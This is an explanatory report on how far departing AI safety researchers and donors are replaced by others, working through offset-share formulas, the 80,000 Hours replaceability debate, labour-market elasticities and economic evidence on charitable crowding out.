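# Whether departing AI safety researchers and funders are replaced, and what that means for counterfactual impact

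## What counts as a departure, a replacement and an impact

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for training methods that make a system reliably do what people intend (alignment), and for ways to catch and contain a system that doesn't. Others work on laws, standards and institutions. The field is small, with somewhat over a thousand people working full-time at organisations devoted to it in 2025, not counting academics and company engineers who do safety work under another name. When one of these people leaves, or a donor who pays them stops giving, others may make up part of the loss. How much that person or donor mattered depends on how much of the loss others make up.

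AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams and pay them like the rest of their staff. Universities house research groups, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do much of the independent work. Governments have also set up institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 employees and £360 million in public money, far more than its American counterpart, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, and the biggest by far is Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Several funders often support the same work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences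 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The UK government has invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. So when one funder leaves, there are often others who could make up the lost money, or who could leave too.

### Four kinds of departure

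In this report, a departure is the end of a contribution someone was making to the field. There are four kinds.

Some people leave the field by retiring, taking up another subject, or going to work on making AI more capable. Other cases are less clear. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems until 2024, left to co-found the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, according to a Wired report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Whether she has left safety work depends on what she does there. People can also leave a safety role but stay at the same company. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, once its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning in which safety was only a related part.

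Other people change employers within the field. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*. DeepMind lost a safety researcher, but his move does not appear to have reduced the number working in the field.

Departures also include people whose employer dismisses them or dissolves their team. When a researcher resigns, the employer usually still wants the work done and looks for someone to do it. But an employer that dissolves a team has often decided it no longer wants those posts, so it is unlikely to hire direct replacements, though colleagues may take over the work.

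Finally, a donor can stop giving or change cause. A fund's closure doesn't always mean that its money is withdrawn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to AI safety projects, announced in August 2026 that it was closing, but Manifund lists a Transformative AI Fund as its successor, and most of the old fund's remaining $2.8 million or so was to go out through another grantmaking scheme. A donor can also drop one recipient without leaving the field. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher, but its other grants for the year stood.

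### The seat, the function and the field

"Replacement" is also ambiguous. After a departure, others can restore the seat, meaning the post on the organisation chart or, if a donor left, the line in a grantee's budget. They can restore the function, meaning the work the seat was created for. Or they can restore the field's total output. Outsiders mostly see the seat, so they tend to mean that when they say someone was replaced.

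In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of getting ready for severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). It then hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been working on AI safety at Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). This filled OpenAI's vacancy but left Anthropic without him. If nobody at Anthropic took over his old work, one person was now doing one of the two safety jobs that two people had once done. In that case, the field's total output fell unless he got enough done in the new post to cover both. If Anthropic had replaced him with someone from a third organisation, the gap would have moved there. This is an inference from how such hires work, and nobody has measured it.

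The same post also shows how losing a seat can differ from losing a function. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the whole preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts separate people own separate risks, so the dispute is largely about the seat, meaning whether there is still a team. If those people together do everything the team did, the function has survived. Constantin worries about the work that belongs to no single subject, since on her account no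 one team now sees all the risks together. That worry seems reasonable, but only someone inside the company could check it.

For donors, the function to replace is finding and judging things to fund, which money alone doesn't supply. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money is held up because only a tiny number of advisers can vet opportunities. A recruiter has reasons to present the job as important, but if the claim is even roughly right, a new donor could match a departed donor's giving dollar for dollar and leave the grantees no better off for some time.

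### Direct impact, counterfactual impact and the offset share

Direct impact is what a person's work or gift produces. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the contribution and what would have happened without it. The usual illustration comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Replaceability*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's main discussion site), describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her direct impact is 100 lives. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. If the other surgeon would have saved 95 of them, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact appears to be 5 lives.

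The entry applies the same question to donors: would someone else have filled the charity's funding gap? It also defines replaceability as "the degree to which their role impact would vary" under the next most likely candidate. Read literally, that definition is backwards, because the hardest person to replace would score highest. In this report, replaceability means how little a role's output would change if the next most likely candidate held it.

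The surgeon story as usually told leaves out the work that the second surgeon would presumably have been doing elsewhere. Suppose she would have saved 60 people at another hospital, where nobody would have replaced her. If the first surgeon takes the job, the two of them save 160 people. If she doesn't, the second surgeon takes it and saves 95, and the other hospital saves none. The difference is 65 lives, which is 13 times the earlier answer. The first surgeon's counterfactual impact is that difference minus whatever good she would have done otherwise.

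To handle this for departures one needs a measure of how much others make up. The offset share, written *s*, is the fraction of a withdrawn contribution, adjusted for quality, that others make up. At *s* = 0 nobody makes up anything, and at *s* = 1 the others restore all of it. The loss to the field is then:

net loss = V(1 − s) − N

*V* is the direct impact the leaver withdraws over the period being considered, and *N* is what their next activity adds to the field. The net loss from leaving equals the counterfactual impact of staying, since both are the difference between a world in which the person stays and one in which they leave.

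For a single post, the offset share breaks down further:

s = p(q − d)

Here *p* is the chance that the employer fills the post, *q* is the replacement's output as a share of *V*, and *d* is the field's loss from the replacement leaving other work, also as a share of *V*. Suppose a researcher's direct impact is 100 units, *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.3. Then *s* = 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32, and the field loses 100 × (1 − 0.32) = 68 units before counting *N*.

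Given the same numbers, sensible people can still disagree about a departure because they count different things. Someone who counts seats sees an 80 per cent chance of no loss. The leaver's old manager, who cares about the function, expects to keep 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the output and lose 44 units. The field's expected loss is 68 units, because the replacement's previous employer loses the other 24. *p* should also account for delay. If the post is empty for six months of a two-year period, it can be filled for at most three quarters of that time.

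The loss depends heavily on *d*. If the replacement is a newcomer who contributed nothing to the field before, *d* is zero and the loss in the example drops to 44. If the replacement comes from another safety job, *d* = x(1 − s′), where *x* is their old output as a share of *V* and *s′* is the offset share for the post they left. An old output of 0.5 and an offset share of 0.4 give the 0.3 used above. Because *s′* depends on its own *d*, the calculation continues through a vacancy chain, a series of posts each emptied to fill the one before, until it reaches a newcomer or a post that stays empty. It is possible for *d* to exceed *q*, in which case *s* is negative and the field would have done better if the employer had left the post vacant.

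Employers sometimes notice this. Researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller research group, are setting up Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders concede that the field is short of experienced researchers and that they may worsen the shortage by "attempting to recruit the same people".

Resolution also illustrates *N*. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he said that he was leaving for family reasons, would start an alignment nonprofit and would keep advising the institute. He also invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job". For a departure like that, *N* is clearly above zero and may well be larger than the loss it offsets. If the researcher in the worked example adds 80 units somewhere else, the net loss is 68 − 80 = −12,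 so the field gains from the move. *N* would be negative for someone who left and then made the safety problem harder.

*N* must also be measured against what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher moves to a post that another good candidate would have taken, *N* is only the difference the researcher makes there, not the job's whole output. The founder of a new organisation doesn't displace another candidate, but the organisation uses money and people that could have gone elsewhere. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some of that money might otherwise have funded other alignment research, and in that case *N* is smaller by whatever that research would have achieved.

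The first formula applies unchanged to donors. *V* is what the gifts were producing, and *N* is zero for a donor who has moved to another cause. The breakdown of *s* changes, because no one is hired to replace a donor. Suppose a donor withdraws $1 million from a research group and a second donor then gives the group $600,000, of which $400,000 would otherwise have gone to a different AI safety group. The first group recovers 60 per cent of its loss, but the field recovers only $200,000. If a dollar does equal good in either group, *s* is 0.2.

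### Why nobody can observe the answer

Every term in these formulas compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs in any one case, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. There is no record of what a departed researcher would have produced by staying, so *V* is a projection from their past work. The replacement's output is at least partly visible, but *d* is a guess because it depends on what they would have done had they stayed in their old job. Even *p* can be hard to judge from outside. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* included a call for expressions of interest from research directors, which showed that the institute would like to hear from such people but not whether Irving's own post was vacant.

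Comparing a team's output before and after a departure doesn't reliably measure the departure's impact, because other conditions change too. The field is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. A team could lose its best researcher and still publish more the next year on a doubled budget, so the comparison would understate the loss. It can just as easily overstate the loss. People often leave because their team is already losing money, computing power or influence with management, and its output would have dropped even if they had stayed.

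Researchers can compare many departures with similar cases where nobody left, preferably using departures unrelated to how the work was going. This gives an average effect for the group. Applying that average to one person still requires choosing values for *p*, *q* and *d*, and small uncertainties in each can combine into a large one. In the worked example, if *p* stays at 0.8 but *q* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and *d* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss before *N* could be anywhere from 36 to 100.

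## The argument that someone else would do the job

If the offset share were close to 1, a departure would hardly matter. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from career advice. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours lesson that the charity now marks as out of date, describes someone who pushes paramedics aside to give his mother first aid after a car crash. He saves her life but damages her spine, and she would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated her. His direct impact is saving a life, but his counterfactual impact is the injury. The lesson then argues that so many people compete to become doctors, aid workers and campaigners that the next in line would be "almost as good", so the difference most people make by taking one of these jobs is "almost zero".

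In April 2012 Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, applied the same reasoning to a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week from age 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in all. He reasoned that if she retired at 47, her colleagues would cover for her until the hospital hired someone, so other surgeons would save the 2,000 people she would otherwise have saved. By this reasoning, her impact is only the difference in skill between her and her substitute, which could be negative. If she would save 3,600 people over a career and her substitute would save 4,000, her choice of surgery means 400 fewer people are saved.

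The argument also supported earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined a charity doctor, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week in a post where her substitute would save nine, so she adds only one. If she becomes a banker and donates instead, she adds nearly everything she gives, because whoever would otherwise have the bank job would probably give little away. Sophie's figures are only illustrative. When MacAskill estimated the effect for a typical graduate, he assumed that half the benefit of her charity work would happen anyway, which is an offset share of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for Sophie.

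Applied to any job, the argument runs:

1. The employer would fill the post anyway.
2. The substitute would do the work nearly as well.
3. The substitute's other work would have been worth little.
4. So most of the person's direct impact would have happened without them.

In the formula *s* = *p*(*q* − *d*), the premises put *p* and *q* near 1 and *d* near 0. The argument works only if all the premises are very nearly true. With *p* and *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.1, the offset share is 0.72. With *p* and *q* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.2, it is 0.48, so more than half of the person's direct impact remains even though each premise is roughly right.

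The argument is plausible in AI safety because able applicants outnumber posts in many hiring rounds. An employer who loses a researcher can go back to people who recently passed its tests. If no other safety team has hired them, hiring one takes nothing from the rest of the field. Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, raised a version of this case in the podcast conversation *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Koehler imagined a world with only a hundred opportunities to do great work, where whoever takes the hundredth leaves the next candidate with nothing comparable to do. Todd agreed that this would make people more replaceable.

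### The 2015 retraction

By then Todd had already used 80,000 Hours' 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* to apologise for how his charity taught the argument. He still thought the argument was good, but it shows only that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact, not how much smaller. Even if half of a large benefit would have happened anyway, the remaining half is still large.

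Todd had seen people use the argument to dismiss both the good they could do at a nonprofit and the harm they might do in a damaging industry. He conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, that a person's direct impact was typically almost nothing, and had been slow to correct it. He worried that this had deterred some people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

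The mistake seems to have been more in how the argument was taught than in the theory. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) had already criticised the "Simple Analysis" for comparing a person only with their hypothetical replacement and ignoring the gap that the replacement leaves somewhere else. According to the retraction, the full analysis was hard to explain and the short version misled people. 80,000 Hours still teaches the paramedic example in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, but uses it there to show that counterfactual impact can be negative.

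Todd's retraction gave a reason to doubt each premise. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The chosen candidate might be much better than the next best. And the candidate who missed out might do good work elsewhere.

### Whether anyone fills the post

Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan addressed the first of these doubts in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). He asked how many extra jobs of a given type there are, on average, when one more person offers to do them. In a competitive market, the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers move to other fields.

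A departure has the opposite effects. Wages edge up, some outsiders come in, and some employers do without. How the loss divides depends on two elasticities, the percentages by which the number of willing workers (*e*ₛ) and the number of posts (*e*ₔ) change when the wage changes by one per cent. The new entrants and the posts that employers cut must together account for the one missing worker, so:

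expected fall in the number of people employed = *e*ₔ / (*e*ₛ + *e*ₔ)

If the elasticities of labor supply and demand are equal, the field loses half a worker for each one who leaves. If workers respond three times as strongly to wages as employers do, it loses a quarter of a worker.

If the loss of a thousand workers changes hiring, at least some of those individual losses must lead an employer to change its hiring. Nobody knows which ones, so each departure has an expected effect equal to its share of the total. This answers the objection that no employer notices one person more or less.

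O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's estimates of how many jobs an extra entrant adds differ widely between occupations. Where a regulator fixes the number of places, as with barristers' training in England, an extra entrant adds almost none. In banking and consultancy he expected less than half a job per entrant, because workers can easily go elsewhere. In charities he expected between half a job and one, because people who badly want charity work don't leave when pay falls. A safety team with a fixed headcount and many candidates is more like barristers' training, while a field of people who care about the cause is more like charities.

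Good data on the elasticities are scarce even for large professions. 80,000 Hours cites two estimates for the supply of nurses to a single hospital, 1.3 to 3.8 from Sullivan (1989) and 0.1 from Staiger and colleagues (2010). If the hospital's demand had an elasticity of 1, other nurses would make up 57 to 79 per cent of a lost post on Sullivan's figures and 9 per cent on Staiger's. AI safety is much smaller and newer than nursing, so any figure for it is a guess.

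Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* described the trading firm Jane Street as hiring every qualified person it could find. Under this "threshold hiring", a new hire displaces nobody, and a departure leaves the firm one person smaller. Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI alignment, doubted this in a comment on Kuhn's post. He asked how the firm had set its threshold, and argued that firms will raise their thresholds if a sector fills up and lower them if people leave. He expected the result to be much closer to ordinary supply and demand.

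Both may be right, over different periods. As Todd pointed out to Koehler, a fast-growing organisation can take years to reach its target size, and many people stay in a job for only about a few years. In 2020 he named AI safety as a field where anyone with enough skill could usually find a job. The founders of Resolution were still describing a shortage of experienced researchers in 2026. So when a senior researcher leaves, I would not put *p* close to 1 over two years, but over ten years Christiano's adjustment has time to work.

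### How good the substitute would be

Employers try to choose the best candidate, so the runner-up should on average be worse. The difference between them is the fit gap. Todd told Koehler that it wouldn't be crazy for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one. In that case, replacement could remove at most half of the top candidate's impact.

The gap in ability between someone who leaves a post and their replacement can be large even when many people apply. If ability were distributed like height, the best two of a thousand applicants would be very close. But if it is heavy-tailed, as large incomes are, a few people are far better than the rest. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a standard heavy-tailed model, the best applicant is on average twice as good as the second best, however many people apply. Todd thinks that skill in these fields is heavy-tailed.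 If he is right, having more applicants makes it more likely that someone fills the post, but doesn't close the gap between that person and the one who left.

However, employers can't see ability directly. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post about banking, suggested that the choice between top candidates is probably close to random. Noisy selection shrinks the real gap in ability between the first and second choice, and sometimes the second choice is better. The person who scores highest on a test is also likely to have been lucky, so scores tend to exaggerate the winner's lead.

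This doubt is weaker for someone leaving a job than for someone applying for one. After three years in a post, a researcher has a record that the employer can judge, and knows the code, the colleagues and which experiments failed. A replacement starts without that knowledge. The original runner-up may no longer be available, so the employer has to choose from current candidates.

### What the substitute leaves behind

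The third premise fails when the substitute comes from another useful post. Suppose a researcher in post A produces 100 units a year and leaves the field. The employer hires someone from post B at another safety organisation, who produced 70 there and produces 80 in post A. That organisation fills post B with a newcomer to the field, who produces 50. The combined output of the two posts falls from 170 to 130.

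| What one counts | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, with its new holder | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Post A, as if nobody replaced the leaver | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both posts, with B refilled | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Both posts, with B left empty | 170 | 80 | 90 |

The true loss is 40, which is twice the estimate from looking only at post A and well under half the estimate from ignoring replacement. If post B stays empty, the loss is 90, almost as bad as no replacement at all, even though the researcher's former employer has a good substitute. If there is a 60 per cent chance that someone fills post B, the expected loss is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60.

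Tracking each person also gives a net loss of 40. The field loses someone whose work is worth 100 and gains a newcomer whose work is worth 50, and the person who changes jobs produces 10 more, so the loss is 100 − 50 − 10 = 40. The same calculation works for a chain of any length. Moves within the field reduce the loss only if they put people in jobs where they do better work. The rest of the recovery has to come from whoever enters the field at the end.

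Having many applicants makes it more likely that the chain of replacements ends with a newcomer rather than an unfilled job. But if the newcomers are mostly junior, when a senior researcher leaves, the field still loses roughly the difference between a senior and a junior researcher, less any gain from reshuffling the people in between. The loss approaches zero only if newcomers soon become as good as the people who left, or if the moves greatly improve how the field uses its staff.

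### Adding up the effects across a field

In a January 2013 essay, listed as "an alternative view" in the EA Forum's reading list on replaceability, Christiano considered how taking a job affects the whole economy. A person who takes one job pushes someone else into a second job, who pushes someone into a third, and so on. Nobody can trace all those moves, so he looked at the total effect. The economy has one more worker, and if it was already using labour roughly efficiently, that worker adds a little of whatever work is most rewarded at the margin. On this view, the particular job hardly matters. A person who chooses work for altruistic reasons changes the overall mix of values in the labour force, which slightly shifts which jobs get done.

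His reasoning implies that when a researcher leaves, the field loses its marginal work rather than the researcher's own projects. If the researcher was on an important project, someone moves over from a less important one, someone else takes that person's place, and the project that ends up undone is one that employers and funders valued least.

For this to happen, people must be able to do each other's jobs, and pay or funding must draw them towards the most valuable ones. Christiano allowed for differences in skill and values, but said his reasoning fails for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs nobody else would consider. He also said he did not know whether his later steps were reasonable. Those steps seem more convincing for software engineers in general than for the few people who can lead a particular line of alignment research. In a small field, the chain of replacements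 can stop after one or two moves.

Todd's 2020 method, set out in the conversation with Koehler, stays closer to the individual job. He divides a person's counterfactual impact by their direct impact and calls the result the replaceability factor, which equals 1 − *s* before counting what a leaver does next. He estimates it from four considerations:

- **Diminishing returns.** An extra worker usually adds less than the average worker produces, because others are already doing the most valuable tasks.
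- **Supply and demand.** One more willing worker raises the number employed by somewhere between zero and one. Todd guessed 0.5 on average, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient".
- **Impact that pay doesn't track.** Some surgeons and academics achieve far more than colleagues on the same salary.
- **Spillovers.** The people displaced go on to do other work, which may serve the same goals.

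Diminishing returns can reduce the loss from a departure even when nobody fills the vacancy. If a researcher who produced 100 units leaves, colleagues can take over the best of that work and drop less valuable tasks of their own. If the tasks they drop were worth 60, the team has made up 40 units. The formula for a single post, *s* = *p*(*q* − *d*), leaves this out because it includes only what a new hire restores. Todd noted that very small organisations can have increasing returns, since extra people let everyone specialise. A four-person team that loses its only engineer may therefore lose more than the engineer's own output.

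Someone joining a field might calculate their impact as follows. The average worker produces 100 units, but an extra one adds 60. Joining raises the number employed by half a person, which adds 30 units. It also displaces half a person, on average, into other work that serves the same goals. That work is worth 40 units for a full-time worker, so the move adds 20. The counterfactual impact is 50 units, compared with 30 if the calculation included only supply and demand. Any skill that the person's salary doesn't reflect would add to the total.

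The spillover distinguishes a community with shared goals. In such a community, Todd argued, two effects balance each other. Someone who takes a job adds all of its output if nobody else would have done it, and gives the field a whole extra person to use elsewhere if somebody else certainly would have. Both results are good, provided there is useful work for the extra person. Koehler's hundredth opportunity is a case where there isn't, although Todd added that the displaced person could always earn money and donate some of it.

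Todd advised people choosing careers not to dwell on replaceability. A correction of about 50 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty about whether an organisation does important work or whether a person will be good at the job. This advice is sensible for someone comparing very different careers. It is less helpful when the job and the person are already known and the question is how much difference their departure makes, because the answer then depends mostly on the correction.

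### The defence of harmful work

People also excuse harmful jobs by arguing that someone else would do them anyway. In an early post on banking, 80,000 Hours assumed for the sake of argument that banking is harmful, and reasoned that an ethical person who takes a bank job displaces someone who would do much the same damage and donate far less. It added that taking the job still does some harm, so it needs a real benefit to justify it.

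Every objection to the replaceability argument for good jobs also applies to harmful ones. Suppose a job does 100 units of harm a year, the employer has a 90 per cent chance of filling it, and the substitute would do 80 units. Refusing the job then prevents 100 − 0.9 × 80 = 28 units, before counting what the substitute would otherwise have done. If the job's total harm is serious, so is the 28 per cent prevented. A talented person may also do more harm than the substitute would. And, as Kuhn observed, an employer that hires everyone who meets its standard will have fewer people for its harmful projects if a qualified candidate refuses. The same reasoning applies to anyone at an AI company who considers its work dangerous. They can't count their contribution to the danger as fully replaceable and their contribution to safety as irreplaceable without explaining why the two differ.

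In its retraction, 80,000 Hours also warns that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do such work. The argument also creates a collective action problem. If every qualified person reasons that refusing would change nothing, the employer never runs short of staff, even though all of them might prefer an agreement to refuse.

Other objections don't depend on consequences. Todd gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. On most non-consequentialist theories, it would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would die either way. MacAskill counters with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save nineteen captives by killing a twentieth who would have died anyway. Even Williams, who used the case against utilitarianism, thought that Jim should probably do it. The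 two cases are compatible because Jim saves nineteen people, while shooting the hitman's victim helps nobody. The fact that someone else would have done the harm makes Jim's choice easier to defend, but wouldn't justify it if he weren't saving the others.

MacAskill thinks that some high earners are in a position like Jim's. A petrochemical engineer who donates most of her salary and causes no more emissions than her substitute would leaves nobody worse off and some people better off. He concedes that a financial trader is a harder case, because her trades may hurt different people than her substitute's would. He defends her if she doesn't intend the harm and her donations do much more good than her trades do harm. He doesn't extend the defence to careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing or child trafficking.

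A separate difficulty is that taking a harmful job may violate a person's integrity. Williams also described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If he refuses, someone more zealous will take it. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, since the work would betray his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George but points to Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to fund Karl Marx, and so arguably served his commitments by taking the job. The comparison works only if the money goes to the cause, and MacAskill acknowledges that colleagues in a lucrative profession may wear down a person's ideals until that person keeps the money. He suggests a public pledge, or even a legally binding deed, as protection. If the engineer and the trader don't donate, they can only argue that someone else would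 have done the harm.

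## Whether other donors give more when one stops

A dollar buys the same research whoever gives it, so replacing a donor's money doesn't raise the problem of fit that replacing a person does. But the loss shrinks only if other donors give more than they had planned. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how donors respond to others' giving, mostly to find out whether public spending on charities discourages private gifts.

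### Donors who care only about the total

The standard model treats a charity's work as a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it no matter who pays. Peter Warr (1983) and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian (1986) assumed that donors care about their own consumption and about the total given to the cause, but not about whose money it is. In this model, when one person gives more, the others cut back because they can get the total they want with less of their own money, and when one person stops, the others give more.

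How much more depends on how many donors there are. Suppose *n* donors each have income *w* and put equal weight on their own consumption *c* and the total given *G*. A simple way to write this is the Cobb-Douglas utility function, in logarithms:

*U* = ln *c* + ln *G*

A donor who gives *g* has *w* − *g* left to consume. Each donor raises *g* until one more dollar would do them equal good in either use, which happens when 1/(*w* − *g*) = 1/*G*, or *G* = *w* − *g*. Since the donors are identical, *G* = *ng*. Each therefore gives *w*/(*n* + 1), and the total is *nw*/(*n* + 1). After one donor leaves, the same reasoning for *n* − 1 donors gives a total of (*n* − 1)*w*/*n*. The total has fallen by *w*/[*n*(*n* + 1)], which is 1/*n* of the departed donor's gift, so:

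*s* = 1 − 1/*n*

If two donors have $300 each, they give $100 each. If one leaves, the other gives $150, which fills half the gap. If ten donors have $110 each, they give $10 each, for a total of $100. If one leaves, the other nine give $11 each, for a total of $99, which fills 90 per cent of the gap. The algebra is the same for a philanthropist who means to give everything away, with "consumption" standing for spending on other causes.

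The model predicts that donors fully offset a public grant funded by taxing them. If the government taxes the two donors $30 each and gives the $60 to the charity, each donor cuts their gift by $30 and the total stays at $200. When a private donor exits, the offset stays below 100 per cent because the departing donor's money leaves too.

In AI safety, one funder is far larger than the rest, so a model with identical donors describes it poorly. Suppose one donor has $900 and ten others have $100 each. The rich donor gives $450. The others would give only if the total were below $100, so they give nothing. If the rich donor leaves, the ten give about $9 each, or $91 in all, which replaces only 20 per cent of the loss. If one of the ten leaves instead, the total doesn't change. So even on assumptions that favour replacement, the effect of a departure depends heavily on who leaves.

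### Donors who also value their own gift

In 1988 the economist James Andreoni showed that the model couldn't explain many simple facts about donations. He then proposed that donors also benefit from the act of giving, and he called this benefit a warm glow. It can include a sense of having done one's part, prestige, or privileges from the charity. Someone else's gift doesn't provide any of this, so in his account donors don't treat other people's money as a perfect substitute for their own.

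To see how this lowers the offset, add the donor's own gift to the utility function with a weight *b*:

*U* = ln *c* + ln *G* + *b* ln *g*

Donors now raise *g* until 1/(*w* − *g*) = 1/*G* + *b*/*g*. Solving this before and after one of the identical donors leaves gives these offset shares:

| Weight on own gift (*b*) | Two donors | Ten donors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no warm glow) | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 41% |
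| 1 | 11% | 4% |

If donors give warm glow a tenth of the weight they put on the total, the ten-donor offset falls from 90 to 41 per cent. As a group grows, each gift becomes a smaller part of the total, so warm glow soon becomes the main reason to give, and one donor's departure doesn't change it. The prediction that larger groups replace a donor more fully therefore holds only if donors feel almost no warm glow. The weights are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them for AI safety donors.

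Both models leave out the charity's fundraising. Dokko (2008), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, added a charity that chooses how much effort to put into fundraising. Dokko showed that private gifts can then fall by a dollar for each dollar of public money, even if donors have a warm glow, because the charity cuts back its fundraising. After a donor leaves, the same mechanism would work in reverse, as the charity asks more people for more money.

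A well-informed donor's gift may also convince others that a group is good and lead them to give more, which economists call crowding in. When that donor leaves, others may take it as bad news and leave too, which makes the offset share negative. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking reviewed four families of theory, including signalling and the behaviour of charities, and concluded that none sufficiently explains the scattered evidence.

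### What happens when public grants change

Measuring crowding out is hard because the same events raise or lower public and private giving together. After a hurricane, governments and individuals both give more to relief charities, so a simple comparison would suggest that grants attract donations even if each grant dollar displaced a private one.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in human services, housing and community work. In the raw data, an extra dollar of government grants went with 2.5 cents more in donations. To isolate the effect of the grants, they used the seniority of the state's members of Congress, which should change a charity's grants without otherwise affecting its donors. Using only the changes in grants that seniority predicted, an extra dollar of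 grants reduced donations by 76 cents.

They then split this fall into the part due to reduced fundraising and the part due to donors' own response. Each grant dollar led charities to spend 14 cents less on fundraising, and each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the reduced fundraising cost them about 80 cents in donations, slightly more than the whole fall. Donors themselves, if anything, gave 4 cents more. When Andreoni and Payne left out one type of charity at a time, the fall ranged from 55 to 77 cents, and reduced fundraising still accounted for at least 80 per cent of it. Adding environmental or youth charities raised the fall to about $1.25, and with environmental charities included, fundraising's share dropped to 72 per cent.

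The central estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 29.5 cents and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34. Congressional seniority also predicts grants only weakly, although Andreoni and Payne got similar answers from three statistical methods, including one designed for weak predictors. The finding about fundraising makes sense in any case, because many donors don't know what grants a charity receives and so could hardly react to them.

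Read in reverse, these figures suggest that a charity that loses $1,000 would spend about $140 more on fundraising and raise about $760 more from donors. After paying for the extra fundraising, it would recover about $615, an offset share of roughly 0.6. But the charities in the sample could do this because they had been raising less than they could, so it would not work for a charity that has already asked everyone it knows.

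Dokko studied what happened after Republicans unexpectedly won control of Congress in 1994 and cut the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), the federal arts funder, by 40 per cent. Dokko compared arts organisations' tax returns for 1995 and 1996 and found that private gifts rose by 60 cents to a dollar for each dollar of government grants lost. Fundraising costs rose by 25 cents, which left the organisations with a net gain of 35 to 75 cents per dollar lost. This is probably the best evidence that private donors can make up for a funder who leaves. But it covers a short period after a very public political fight, which gave arts patrons who opposed the cut an unusual reason to give.

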